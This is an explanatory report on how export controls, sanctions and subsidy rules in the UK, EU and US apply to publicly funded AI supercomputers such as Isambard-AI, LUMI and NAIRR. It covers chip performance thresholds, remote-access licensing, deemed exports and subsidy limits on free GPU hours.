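# Export control and subsidy control obligations for publicly funded AI compute

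## What public AI compute is and where the two sets of rules touch it

Public AI compute is computing capacity for AI that a public body pays for and allocates to users, usually without charge. In practice, this means time on a supercomputer, a machine in which thousands of connected processors work in parallel. The most important processors for AI are GPUs (graphics processing units), chips designed for drawing images that also suit the arithmetic of training neural networks. Users receive time on these chips, not money, and funders measure the award in GPU hours (one GPU used for one hour).

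Such a machine is subject to both export control and subsidy control. Export control limits who may use the machine, for what purpose, and where the results may go, because its chips, and some of what people do with them, have military uses. Subsidy control (in the EU, State aid law) limits how much free computing a business may have, because free computing gives it an advantage over competitors who pay for theirs. Different authorities enforce the two, but both can apply to the same user account, and complying with them takes the user time. Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), which draws on ten interviews in Poland, five of them with AI start-ups, found that founders welcome free compute provided it arrives quickly and with little bureaucracy. The sample is small, and neither Polish facility was running yet, but every compliance check adds to the paperwork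 those founders hoped to avoid.

### The machines

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two machines, one at Bristol and one at Cambridge. The EU and participating states buy most of the large European systems together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). The sizes below are from *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder; the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*; EuroHPC JU's published catalogue of systems; and, for Finland's national machine, CSC's *National supercomputer Roihu*. World ranks are from the November 2026 TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers.

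| System | Operator | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | University of Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips |
| Zenith, UK | University of Cambridge | AMD MI355X GPUs, eight to a node |
| JUPITER, Germany | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | 1 exaflop (a billion billion operations a second); 5th in the world |
| LUMI, Finland | CSC | AMD GPUs; 11th |
| Leonardo, Italy | CINECA | 13,824 Nvidia GPUs; 13th |
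| Arrhenius, Sweden | NAISS | 1,528 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips; 45th |
| Roihu, Finland | CSC | 528 Nvidia GH200 chips |

Cambridge opened Zenith, the newer of the two British systems, for early access in August 2026. Zenith is a £36 million upgrade of Dawn, a machine with 1,024 Intel GPUs, and UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on its Gateway access route on 15 October. The national computing centres of Finland (CSC) and Sweden (NAISS) serve both domestic researchers and users from the rest of Europe. CSC uses separate machines for the two groups.

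Axner (2026) counted 30,324 GPUs in EuroHPC systems in January, with 27,104 more to come from JUPITER, Arrhenius and Greece's Daedalus. LUMI-AI, a €387.8 million machine for the same Finnish site as LUMI, should open in 2027 with ten times LUMI's AI capacity, according to UT HPC's *Estonia Secures Continued Access to World-Class Supercomputing Through Next-Generation LUMI* (2026). The EU also plans "gigafactories", and Interface cites reports that the Commission is considering seven sites of roughly 75,000 to 100,000 GPUs each, though the number has shifted repeatedly.

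The United States instead pools federal machines and donated private services in its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which has a shared portal. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) listed Microsoft's cloud and model services from OpenAI and Anthropic among the private offers, with Amazon's and Google's clouds paused. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) counts more than 800 projects supported by the pilot since 2024. In September 2026, the NSF set up an operations center under the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run NAIRR for the long term. Because the resources belong to many providers, the operator differs between NAIRR projects.

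### How users get time

British companies and universities apply to UKRI through an online portal. The Gateway route gives up to 10,000 GPU hours for use within three months, equivalent to running four or five GPUs continuously or all of Isambard-AI for a little under two hours. Government guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, describes two larger routes. Rapid Access gives up to 20,000 hours to small and medium-sized companies still developing a product. Innovator, which closed to applications in January 2026, has allocations of 50,000 to 150,000 hours. For Gateway, staff from UKRI and the sponsoring government department lightly review each application and sort applications into three tiers. They then allocate hours every fortnight, partly by lottery and with a preference for newcomers.

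Companies in the EU mainly get public AI compute through AI factories, each of which combines an AI supercomputer with a data centre and support services. EuroHPC JU oversees 19 of them. Its *AI Factories Access Calls* offers three modes. Playground lets small firms and beginners try the technology within two working days. Fast Lane provides up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months, and Large Scale provides more than that for up to a year. All three are free to small companies and start-ups working on AI. Other industrial users can buy time at commercial rates, according to LUMI's page for applicants. Academics and public bodies have a separate call for science.

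NAIRR takes proposals from researchers and educators at US institutions. According to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, reviewers for the pilot's call decide on requests monthly, and awards last twelve months.

### Four parties

The funder pays for the machine and generally decides who gets time on it. For AIRR, the funder is UKRI and a government department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The operator runs the machine, as Bristol does for Isambard-AI and CSC does for LUMI. The user institution is the university or company whose staff use the machine, and the individual user is the person with the account.

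Under the Isambard-AI grant terms, as summarised in STFC's *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), UKRI manages eligibility and allocation, and users must accept Bristol's access terms (the contract that comes with an account). *The Isambards* (Williams, 2025) puts the university's own share of the machine's time at 5%. This arrangement matters for compliance because Bristol holds the machine's supply contracts but mostly serves users chosen by others.

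Operators also differ on whom they contract with. Anyone who clicks to accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* enters a contract on behalf of their employer and warrants that they have the authority to do so. Because the institution answers for the user, a person who leaves it loses the account. LUMI contracts with the individual. Its general terms (LUMI, 2026) make the user responsible for obeying export law and the project's principal investigator responsible for checking each member's identity.

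### Export control, sanctions and subsidies

Exporting means sending a controlled item from one country to another. Emailing a controlled file abroad counts, and so can placing it where someone abroad can open it. Re-exporting means sending the item on from one foreign country to another. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, also apply to re-exports of US-made goods, so they would still apply if a Finnish centre sold its US-made servers to a buyer in a third country. The EAR treat some disclosures to foreign nationals inside the United States as exports too, known as deemed exports.

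An exporter may need a licence because an item is on a control list or because of its purpose or recipient. Control lists consist largely of dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. For users of the Swedish national centre, NAISS (2026) identifies nuclear and materials science, electronics, computing, telecommunications, information security, aerospace and propulsion as the most likely areas. Controls based on purpose or recipient, called end-use controls, apply even to unlisted items. For example, an exporter needs a licence to send unlisted fluid-dynamics software to a group known to be designing missiles for an embargoed state.

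Sanctions are separate from export control, which starts with an item and its use. Governments impose sanctions for foreign policy reasons to restrict dealings with particular countries, organisations or people. NAISS therefore refuses an account to a member of a sanctioned institute even if the project concerns bird migration. The two regimes overlap because the EU's Russia sanctions also ban exports of dual-use items.

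A subsidy, in UK law, is financial assistance from public resources that gives an enterprise an advantage over others and can affect competition, trade or investment. An enterprise is any body that offers goods or services on a market, which can include a university for part of its work. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 counts the provision of goods or services as financial assistance, alongside grants and loan guarantees. Free GPU hours can therefore be a subsidy even though no money changes hands, because the company avoids a bill that its competitor has to pay. On its page for the Gateway route, UKRI tells applicants that "No funding is provided" but also that all AIRR awards fall under the Act. Free compute can also be State aid under EU law, because the treaty article on State aid covers aid "in any form whatsoever".

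The same machine can raise a subsidy control problem without an export control problem, or the reverse. A firm with no foreign staff, data or customers may never trigger export control but still receive more free compute hours than subsidy rules allow. A physics group doing fundamental research is exposed to export control but not to subsidy control.

| | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
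|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Export Control Act 2002; Export Control Order 2008 | Regulation 2021/821, with national acts such as Finland's 500/2024 and Sweden's 2000:1064 | Export Control Reform Act 2018; EAR |
| Sanctions | Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 | Council regulations, such as 833/2014 and 269/2014 on Russia | Treasury Department sanctions regulations |
| Subsidies | Subsidy Control Act 2022 | Articles 107 to 109 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | No general equivalent; cost rules for federal grants |

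Bristol's access terms also include the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets British ministers review and block acquisitions of sensitive companies and assets.

### One project, from application to publication

A hypothetical twelve-person company in Leeds wants to train a model to find cracks in wind-turbine blades from drone photographs, with a university materials group as its partner. The example follows UKRI's and Bristol's actual procedure.

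Some rules attach to the chips, so they apply before the company learns of the scheme. LUMI (2026) classifies its hardware as a dual-use item in the export annex to its terms, and explains that US restrictions bind it through its contracts with American vendors. NAISS gives the same account of its purchases. The operator passes those conditions on to every user, so a European researcher can be bound by American rules through a contract without having bought anything American.

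A company applying for free compute hours states its project costs and any earlier subsidies, and UKRI caps the value of the compute at a share of those costs, called the support ratio. Academic applicants do not state their costs. If UKRI accepts the project, the offer letter includes a subsidy notice where the Act requires one. If the company later runs short of hours and asks for a 50% top-up, UKRI assesses the subsidy again.

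The application also lists the people who will use the compute. UKRI requires an official email address that identifies each member by name, and rejects Gmail addresses. Operators screen names and employers against sanctions lists or assign that duty to someone else, as LUMI does with the project manager. Their rules on nationality differ: NAISS bases its restrictions on a user's conduct, affiliation and current location, and typically not on citizenship, while Bristol warns that special regulations govern use by nationals of certain countries.

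Logging in from Leeds raises no export question of its own, but logging in during a trip to Tbilisi might. Under Bristol's terms, access from outside the UK needs particular care. NAISS allows access to its own machines only from the EU and a short list of other countries, such as Norway, Japan and the United States. Eligibility for computing time is separate from permission to connect. Institutions in Georgia, Türkiye and Tunisia qualify for the EU's share of time on the older EuroHPC machines, but none of these countries is on the NAISS list.

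The next step is transferring code and data. Drone photographs probably raise no export control problem, but the materials group's files on carbon-fibre composites might if the group also works for an aerospace manufacturer, because the control lists include technical data on some composites. Bristol lets users send and receive data only from locations that the university or UKRI approved during its checks. The purpose of the work also matters at this stage, since an unlisted crack detector could still fall under an end-use control if the company meant it for a foreign military's drones.

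Training a model produces weights, the learned numbers that together with the code make the model usable. NAISS forbids users to transfer models and weights to restricted countries or organisations, including through cloud storage and shared repositories. The ban also covers knowledge that results from the work, and LUMI forbids users to transfer competences to such countries.

Both sets of rules matter when the company publishes its model weights. Under a heading on subsidy control, Bristol's terms require users to make all results freely available and forbid any commercial use of the system. Yet the company got access through a scheme that invites businesses to do experimental development, and Rapid Access exists to support products on their way to market, so it is hard to tell from the documents alone what the company is allowed to sell. LUMI avoids this problem by letting an industrial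 user agree different terms by contract. On the export side, posting the weights openly makes them available to everyone, including recipients to whom the company could not lawfully have sent them directly.

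## Export controls on the chips inside a public supercomputer

US export law applies to the processors inside Isambard-AI and LUMI because the United States lists the most powerful AI chips as controlled items, and the controls still apply after a British or Finnish centre buys and installs the hardware. They have little effect on most European operators at the time of purchase, because their countries are US allies. They matter more when an operator later sells the machine, ships parts of it across a border or houses equipment for someone else.

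### How fast a chip must be to need a licence

The EAR include a list of controlled items, each with its own code, and BIS added two codes for AI hardware in October 2022. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022), 3A090 covers the chips, while 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them. A loose GPU therefore falls under 3A090, and a server containing GPUs under 4A090.

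Speed determines whether a chip is on the list. BIS measures it as total processing performance (TPP), for which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Neural networks mostly perform multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Chip makers count each one as two operations, so the speed on a datasheet already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula. The TPP is therefore the datasheet speed multiplied by the number of bits.

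For the GH200, the chip in Isambard-AI and Roihu, Nvidia's datasheet gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. BIS counts only dense operations, without the shortcut, and the dense speed is half as high:

1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion operations per second

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip then does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. National Law Review also lists 15,832 for the H100 and H200, Nvidia's GPUs of the same generation.

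BIS (2023) set the current threshold in October 2023. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry, and the GH200 has a TPP more than three times that. A slower chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers somewhat weaker chips.

### Why US law still applies abroad

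According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, the United States claims jurisdiction over goods that originate in the US, ship from the US, contain more than a set minimum share of US content (usually 25%), or are made abroad with certain US technology or equipment. The last ground, called the foreign direct product rule, matters for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of them.

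BIS has a version of this rule for advanced chips that applies worldwide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under this version, a foreign-made 3A090 chip remains subject to the EAR after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. The Nvidia chips in JUPITER therefore have the same status as those in a machine from an American supplier, even though the French company Eviden built the supercomputer.

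Once the chips are abroad, US law applies to re-exports and in-country transfers. Re-exports include shipments from Finland to Estonia, even though EU law treats the two countries as a single market. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, even if the hardware doesn't move. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS treats a switch from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this binds whoever has the hardware, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. The firm also doubts that Congress has given BIS the authority for every part of the rule.

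BIS enforces these rules against foreign conduct. BIS's *News and Updates* reports a $36 million penalty in June 2026 for the German company Bosch, which had shipped sensors and software to Huawei from outside the United States. In February 2026, Applied Materials paid about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the goods, for sending chipmaking machines to China through its Korean subsidiary. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Bosch's small compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with a new rule, and that staff at Applied Materials wrongly used a test from import law. Neither case involved a deliberate smuggling ring, and a university with one export control officer could make either mistake.

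### Which buyers need a licence

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends mainly on where the chips are going and who ultimately owns the recipient. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the ones that matter most for chips are D:1 (national security concerns, for example Georgia and Vietnam), D:4 (missile technology, for example Saudi Arabia) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran). The United Kingdom, Germany, Finland and Sweden are in none of these three.

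In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to replace this system with a worldwide licence requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule, which put countries into three tiers. Close allies were exempt, BIS would normally approve applications from a middle tier, and it would normally refuse them for countries such as China. The rule would have divided the EU, with ten member states, including Finland, Sweden and Germany, in the top tier with the United Kingdom, and others, including Greece and Poland, in the middle one. A separate allowance let a customer buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. At 15,832 TPP per chip, that is about 1,700 GH200s, less than a third of the number in Isambard-AI.

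The tiers never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) noted that the older chip controls stayed in place. The rule remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it through the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026. That removed the tiers, the special status for approved data centres and the control on model weights, so any compliance guide that still relies on them is out of date.

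Some exporters seem to have assumed that the pause covered more than it did. BIS corrected this on 31 May 2026 in guidance that restated a requirement from November 2023. Advanced chips need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the recipient itself is located. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) concludes that exporters must trace ownership before they ship. The headquarters rule is the most likely to cause problems for a European centre within Europe, because a Chinese-owned hosting company in Frankfurt counts as a restricted buyer.

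Sales to China itself became slightly easier in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS now reviews those applications case by case. The H200 is its own example. The conditions are strict:

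- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product, measured in TPP.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.
- The applicant must list intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with a parent company there, and show how the buyer will keep out military users and blacklisted parties.
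- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass model weights trained on them to an end user missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees.

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States. For re-exports to China, BIS kept the presumption of denial. Nvidia in California could therefore apply to sell new H200s to a company in Shanghai with some chance of success, while a European university that applied to sell its used GH200s to the same company would expect a refusal, even though the two chips have the same TPP. The new policy may matter little in practice, because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026.

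In July 2026, BIS raised the general status of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, except for approved recipients on a published list. Every end user must be on that list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes three kinds of approved recipient: UAE government agencies, subsidiaries of certain large US cloud companies, and two local AI companies whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies". The approval for government agencies does not cover their contractors or grantees, or state-owned companies. A university in Abu Dhabi that runs a cluster on a government grant would probably need a licence.

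The remote-access rule then added five countries where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out how these fit with the older requirements. The position in December 2026 for a chip such as the GH200 is:

| Recipient | Licence needed? | Exceptions and review |
|---|---|---|
| In the UK, Germany, Finland or Sweden | No | Unless one of the last two rows applies |
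| In a D:1 or D:4 country, such as Georgia or Saudi Arabia | Yes | |
| In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes | Not if the recipient is US-headquartered and the supplier reports monthly |
| In the UAE | Yes | Not if all recipients are on the approved list |
| In China or Macau | Yes | Case by case for H200-class chips shipped from the US; otherwise presumption of denial |
| In another D:5 country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
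| Anywhere, with headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Yes | Presumption of denial, except for H200-class chips shipped from the US to China or Macau |
| A data centre anywhere that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than 12 million TPP | Yes | Case by case |

The groups' membership changes. BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still listed it among restricted countries in November. An operator therefore has to check the EAR directly.

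### EU and UK control lists

An operator in Europe must also comply with its own country's export law. CSC's *Export restrictions and sanctions* (2025) classifies the centre's hardware as dual-use, as LUMI does, and also the services that run on it. It does not name the entry on the EU list, but the most likely one is 4A003, which covers powerful computers and also appears on the UK list.

That entry uses a different measure from the American one. It counts 64-bit operations, the kind that weather models and physics simulations need, and multiplies them by 0.9 for processors of this type. The threshold is 70 trillion weighted operations per second. A GH200 does about 34 trillion, or roughly 31 trillion after weighting, so three linked together exceed it. Almost any AI supercomputer is therefore controlled in the EU and the UK as a complete computer, whether or not its individual chips are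 controlled.

It is less clear whether EU controls cover chips sold separately. In 2025 the European Commission added some advanced computing circuits to the EU control list, but it gave programmable logic chips as its example, not GPUs. A centre that sells GPUs separately may therefore find that EU and US rules treat them differently. Shipments out of the EU or the UK may need two licences, one from the national authority and one from BIS.

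### How purchase contracts extend US rules

The EAR apply directly to an operator when it re-exports or transfers a chip. Contracts apply US rules more widely, because vendors include the rules in their terms and centres such as LUMI and NAISS pass them on to their users. At CSC, such terms come from subcontractors and software providers as well as from the American hardware vendors.

CSC can enforce its terms of use against a user who breaks US sanctions, even if no US agency would have a case against that person. It has a strong reason to do so, because a breach could threaten its supply of parts, software updates and future machines.

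The remote-access rule adds to what vendors put into these contracts. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships advanced chips without a licence must notify the recipient that certain later uses will need one. The supplier must also ask whether the data centre's customers come from restricted countries. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier cannot safely go ahead with the sale. A public operator that wants new GPUs must therefore be able to describe its users to an American company, including those chosen by a funder such as UKRI.

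### Buying, moving, selling, scrapping and hosting

A British or Finnish public body can normally buy US chips without a licence. Buying Chinese chips is not a safe way to avoid US rules. BIS warned in May 2025 that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, "risks violating" the EAR, because their makers may have used US technology without a licence.

Moving racks between two halls of the same university changes neither the user nor the use. Sending them abroad is a re-export, even as a loan or gift. If a European centre donated retired GH200 nodes to a university in Tbilisi, it would ordinarily need a US licence. Sending a faulty board to a workshop in Malaysia for repair now also needs a licence, unless the workshop belongs to a US company and the monthly reports are in order, or one of the remaining licence exceptions applies.

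The seller has to establish who owns the buyer, and a local address is not enough. It also has to consider where the hardware will go next. The EAR prohibit dealing in an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability. A broker who offers an unusually high price and will not name the final customer is a warning sign.

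A working GPU stays on the control list after its owner writes it off. Giving it to a recycler changes the user, and a recycler that sells working boards abroad is re-exporting them. Destroying the processors removes the risk but forfeits any resale value. Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS guidance from May 2026 allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of chips they already had. This permission lasts "until further notice" and does not cover sales to restricted buyers.

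**Hosting.** Some centres house machines that a foreign partner has paid for. If the partner is headquartered in China, placing the machine elsewhere does not remove the licence requirement. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's view that the requirement has always covered hardware bought on behalf of such an entity, directly or indirectly, and hardware for which it is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves.

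A partner that only receives computing time comes under the 12 million TPP limit instead. That equals 758 GH200 chips, or 14% of Isambard-AI and about half of Sweden's Arrhenius. Roihu totals only 8.4 million TPP, so CSC could not exceed the limit with that machine alone, though BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. A normal research allocation is far below the limit, but a national partnership that reserved a large share of a machine for Chinese companies could approach it.

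### Bills in the US Congress

Three bills that would tighten the rules further were close to becoming law in early December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. The final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to vote.

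The Chip Security Act would affect public supercomputers most directly. It would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking for advanced chips sent abroad or monitoring of the stock. The reported terms show no exemption for allied countries, so a new machine in Bristol or Jülich could come with tracking that its operator must keep running. Nvidia and others in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors for US government audits.

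The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also includes provisions on remote access, which Congress has taken up separately in the Remote Access Security Act. The chip restrictions would change little for European operators, since BIS already refuses most re-exports to those countries. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the MATCH Act would compel US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. That matters to the Dutch manufacturer ASML but hardly to a computing centre.

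## When logging in from abroad counts as an export

When a researcher in Tbilisi logs in to a supercomputer in Finland, the chips stay in Finland, so the rules on shipping hardware do not apply. Whether anyone needs a licence depends on what happens during the session. She might use the machine's computing power, so that only commands and results cross the border. She might receive controlled software or technology, for instance by opening a source code file. She might also get help from the centre's staff, which becomes a legal problem if her project has a forbidden purpose, such as designing a missile. One session can include all of these, and the law treats each separately.

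| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using computing power | Not an export, but the data centre may need a licence for its chips | Not an export, but sanctions can forbid it | Not an export, but sanctions can forbid it |
| Receiving controlled software or technology | Export; also a deemed export if a foreign national receives source code or technology inside the US | Export if the recipient is outside the EU | Export if the recipient is outside the UK |
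| Getting help with a forbidden end use | US persons need a licence to give it | Provider needs a licence after a warning from the authorities, and must report what it knows | Provider needs a licence if it knows of the weapons purpose or the authorities have warned it |

### Computing power in US law

BIS decided early on that renting out computing power is not an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. WilmerHale quotes the reasoning that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer receives the results of calculations run on a GPU that stays with the provider.

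BIS treated hosted software the same way. A foreign customer's use of a controlled program on an American server was not an export as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Sanctions could still apply, since they can forbid services as well as goods.

The 2009 view became controversial after BIS began restricting AI chips in 2022. Chinese companies that could no longer buy the chips could still rent them abroad. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly appeared among the ten largest importers of the most advanced US AI chips. Smugglers probably sent some of those chips on to China, but renting them out appeared lawful under BIS's interpretation of the rules at the time.

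In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their customers. According to a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, US providers and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programmes, as other industries already do, and the government could restrict malicious users' access. Among other risks, BIS was concerned that foreign actors would train large AI models on American clouds for use in cyberattacks.

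BIS had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI-training part of the proposal. In June 2026, a congressional sponsor of the Cloud Security Act was still presenting identity checks as a matter for new legislation.

**The May 2025 guidance.** On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement on training AI models for companies headquartered in China, other D:5 countries or Macau. It identified three activities that can need a licence:

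- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for such companies
- switching chips already installed abroad to that use
- support for the training by a US person, wherever that person works

The licence requirement applies if the supplier, operator or US person knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence body. Training a shopping model for a Chinese retailer would not need a licence on this ground. An American engineer at a British university could break US law by helping to train a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency, even on a machine with no American chips. BIS also warned that it might blacklist foreign companies for such training even where the EAR did not apply to them.

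The November 2026 remote-access rule goes further because it depends on who the customer is and how much computing power they get, whatever the model is for. It still does not treat logging in as an export. The licence requirement applies to the chips, once a data centre passes the limit of 12 million TPP for companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed but not entirely overturned its old position.

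Under this rule, the citizenship of a public operator's individual users does not matter. A Chinese doctoral student employed by a Finnish university, for example, does not count as a company headquartered in China. The status of a partner university in China is less clear. In the preamble to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), most passages refer to "companies" but one refers to "an entity", and the preamble does not explain whether a university counts.

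The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's example of a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a company inside them. If a London start-up used public GPU hours to train a model for a client in Shenzhen, those hours would count towards the limit, and the operator could count them only if it knew about the client. BIS also adds up the capacity of linked data centres, including sites joined only by a digital network, so two national machines that pass jobs to each other as one pool might share a single limit.

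The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because, as National Law Review points out, chips installed there have never been exported. It therefore does not limit the American machines in NAIRR or a commercial cloud region in Virginia. The remaining exception covers commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS, but there is no exception for academic research.

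Data centres abroad that were already over the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition that licence would lift.

BIS also applies its 2023 ban on supplying China-headquartered companies to past deals in which such a company was only the main remote user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". Those claims are hard to reconcile with BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions, although the opinions concerned renting capacity and the 2023 ban concerns shipping chips. A careful operator would still check its past contracts against BIS's reading, because BIS decides whom to investigate.

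### Computing power in EU and UK law

The EU has no equivalent of the 2009 opinion, so the answer depends on the definitions in Regulation 2021/821. The regulation covers the export of dual-use items, which its control list, Annex I, sorts into equipment, testing and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. Computing time fits none of these categories. The regulation controls some services separately, as brokering and technical assistance.

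CSC therefore goes further than the regulation when it classifies its services, as well as its hardware, as dual-use items, because access to a listed computer is not itself a listed item. CSC's own rules also don't apply this classification consistently. If computing time were a listed item, CSC would need an export licence to let someone use it from India or Georgia, but its terms forbid use only in countries subject to sanctions.

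NAISS describes the same regulation more cautiously, saying that hardware, software, models and results may "in some circumstances" be controlled, and that access to its services may be too. It presents its ban on connecting from most countries as its own operational policy. The European Commission's 2021 compliance guidance for research organisations also covers technical assistance and transfers of goods, software and technology.

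CSC is right that research results can be dual-use items, because a result may be technology as the regulation defines it. CSC's terms also bind users by contract, however a court would interpret the definition.

The EU's October 2025 sanctions package explicitly bans EU operators from providing high-performance computing, including access to GPUs, to the Russian government or to organisations established in Russia. That ban would have been largely unnecessary if the dual-use regulation already covered computing time.

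The position in Britain is much the same. For dual-use items, Great Britain applies the Export Control Order 2008 and the EU's previous regulation, 428/2009, which it kept after Brexit. Neither lists computing time as an item.

### Receiving software or technology

Under all three systems, sending controlled software or technology abroad electronically is an export. Technology here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as drawings, process settings or a technical manual.

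Under the EU regulation, transmitting software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU is an export, and so is making it available in electronic form to people outside the EU. On that wording, a project leader in Helsinki probably exports a controlled file by giving a colleague in India access to the folder, even if the colleague never opens it. Reading technology out over the telephone is also an export. The exporter is whoever decides to transmit the material or make it available, which can be an individual researcher.

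The British definition has the same elements but uses the UK's border. Sending listed software from Bristol to Jülich is therefore an export, although Britain has an open general licence for most dual-use exports to EU countries. The EU's general authorisation for close partners covers most exports to Britain. Both permissions have conditions, such as registration and record-keeping.

European law is less clear about someone abroad who runs a controlled program on the cluster but cannot copy it. BIS has said that this is not an export, but the European phrase "making available in an electronic form" could be read more widely to include it, since the person abroad can use the software. An operator that hosts listed engineering software would do well to ask its national authority before opening the program to users abroad.

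Under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. Release includes letting the person read the material, so a foreign postdoctoral researcher in Illinois who opens a controlled source file on a NAIRR machine can trigger a licence requirement without downloading anything. The rule does not cover compiled programs, which people can run but not easily read, or releases to US permanent residents.

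BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule also applies outside the United States, where such a release is called a deemed re-export. If a British university shows US-controlled source code to an Indian employee in Bristol, BIS treats this as a re-export to India, though it exempts some releases to regular employees.

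The duty falls mainly on whoever shares the material. BIS advised in 2011 that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export merely because one of its foreign administrators sees customers' controlled data, since the customer is the exporter. An American centre could, however, make a deemed export if it gave the same administrator controlled technology of its own.

The EU and the UK have no general counterpart to the deemed-export rule. A Chinese citizen who works in Espoo can normally read a listed source file there without an export licence. If she reads the same file from Shanghai, giving her access counts as an export.

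### Help with a forbidden end use

Supercomputing centres provide machine time, and their staff also speed up programs, debug code and teach courses, often by video call with people in other countries. The EU regulation calls this technical assistance, which it defines broadly to include advice, training, passing on working knowledge and "any other technical service".

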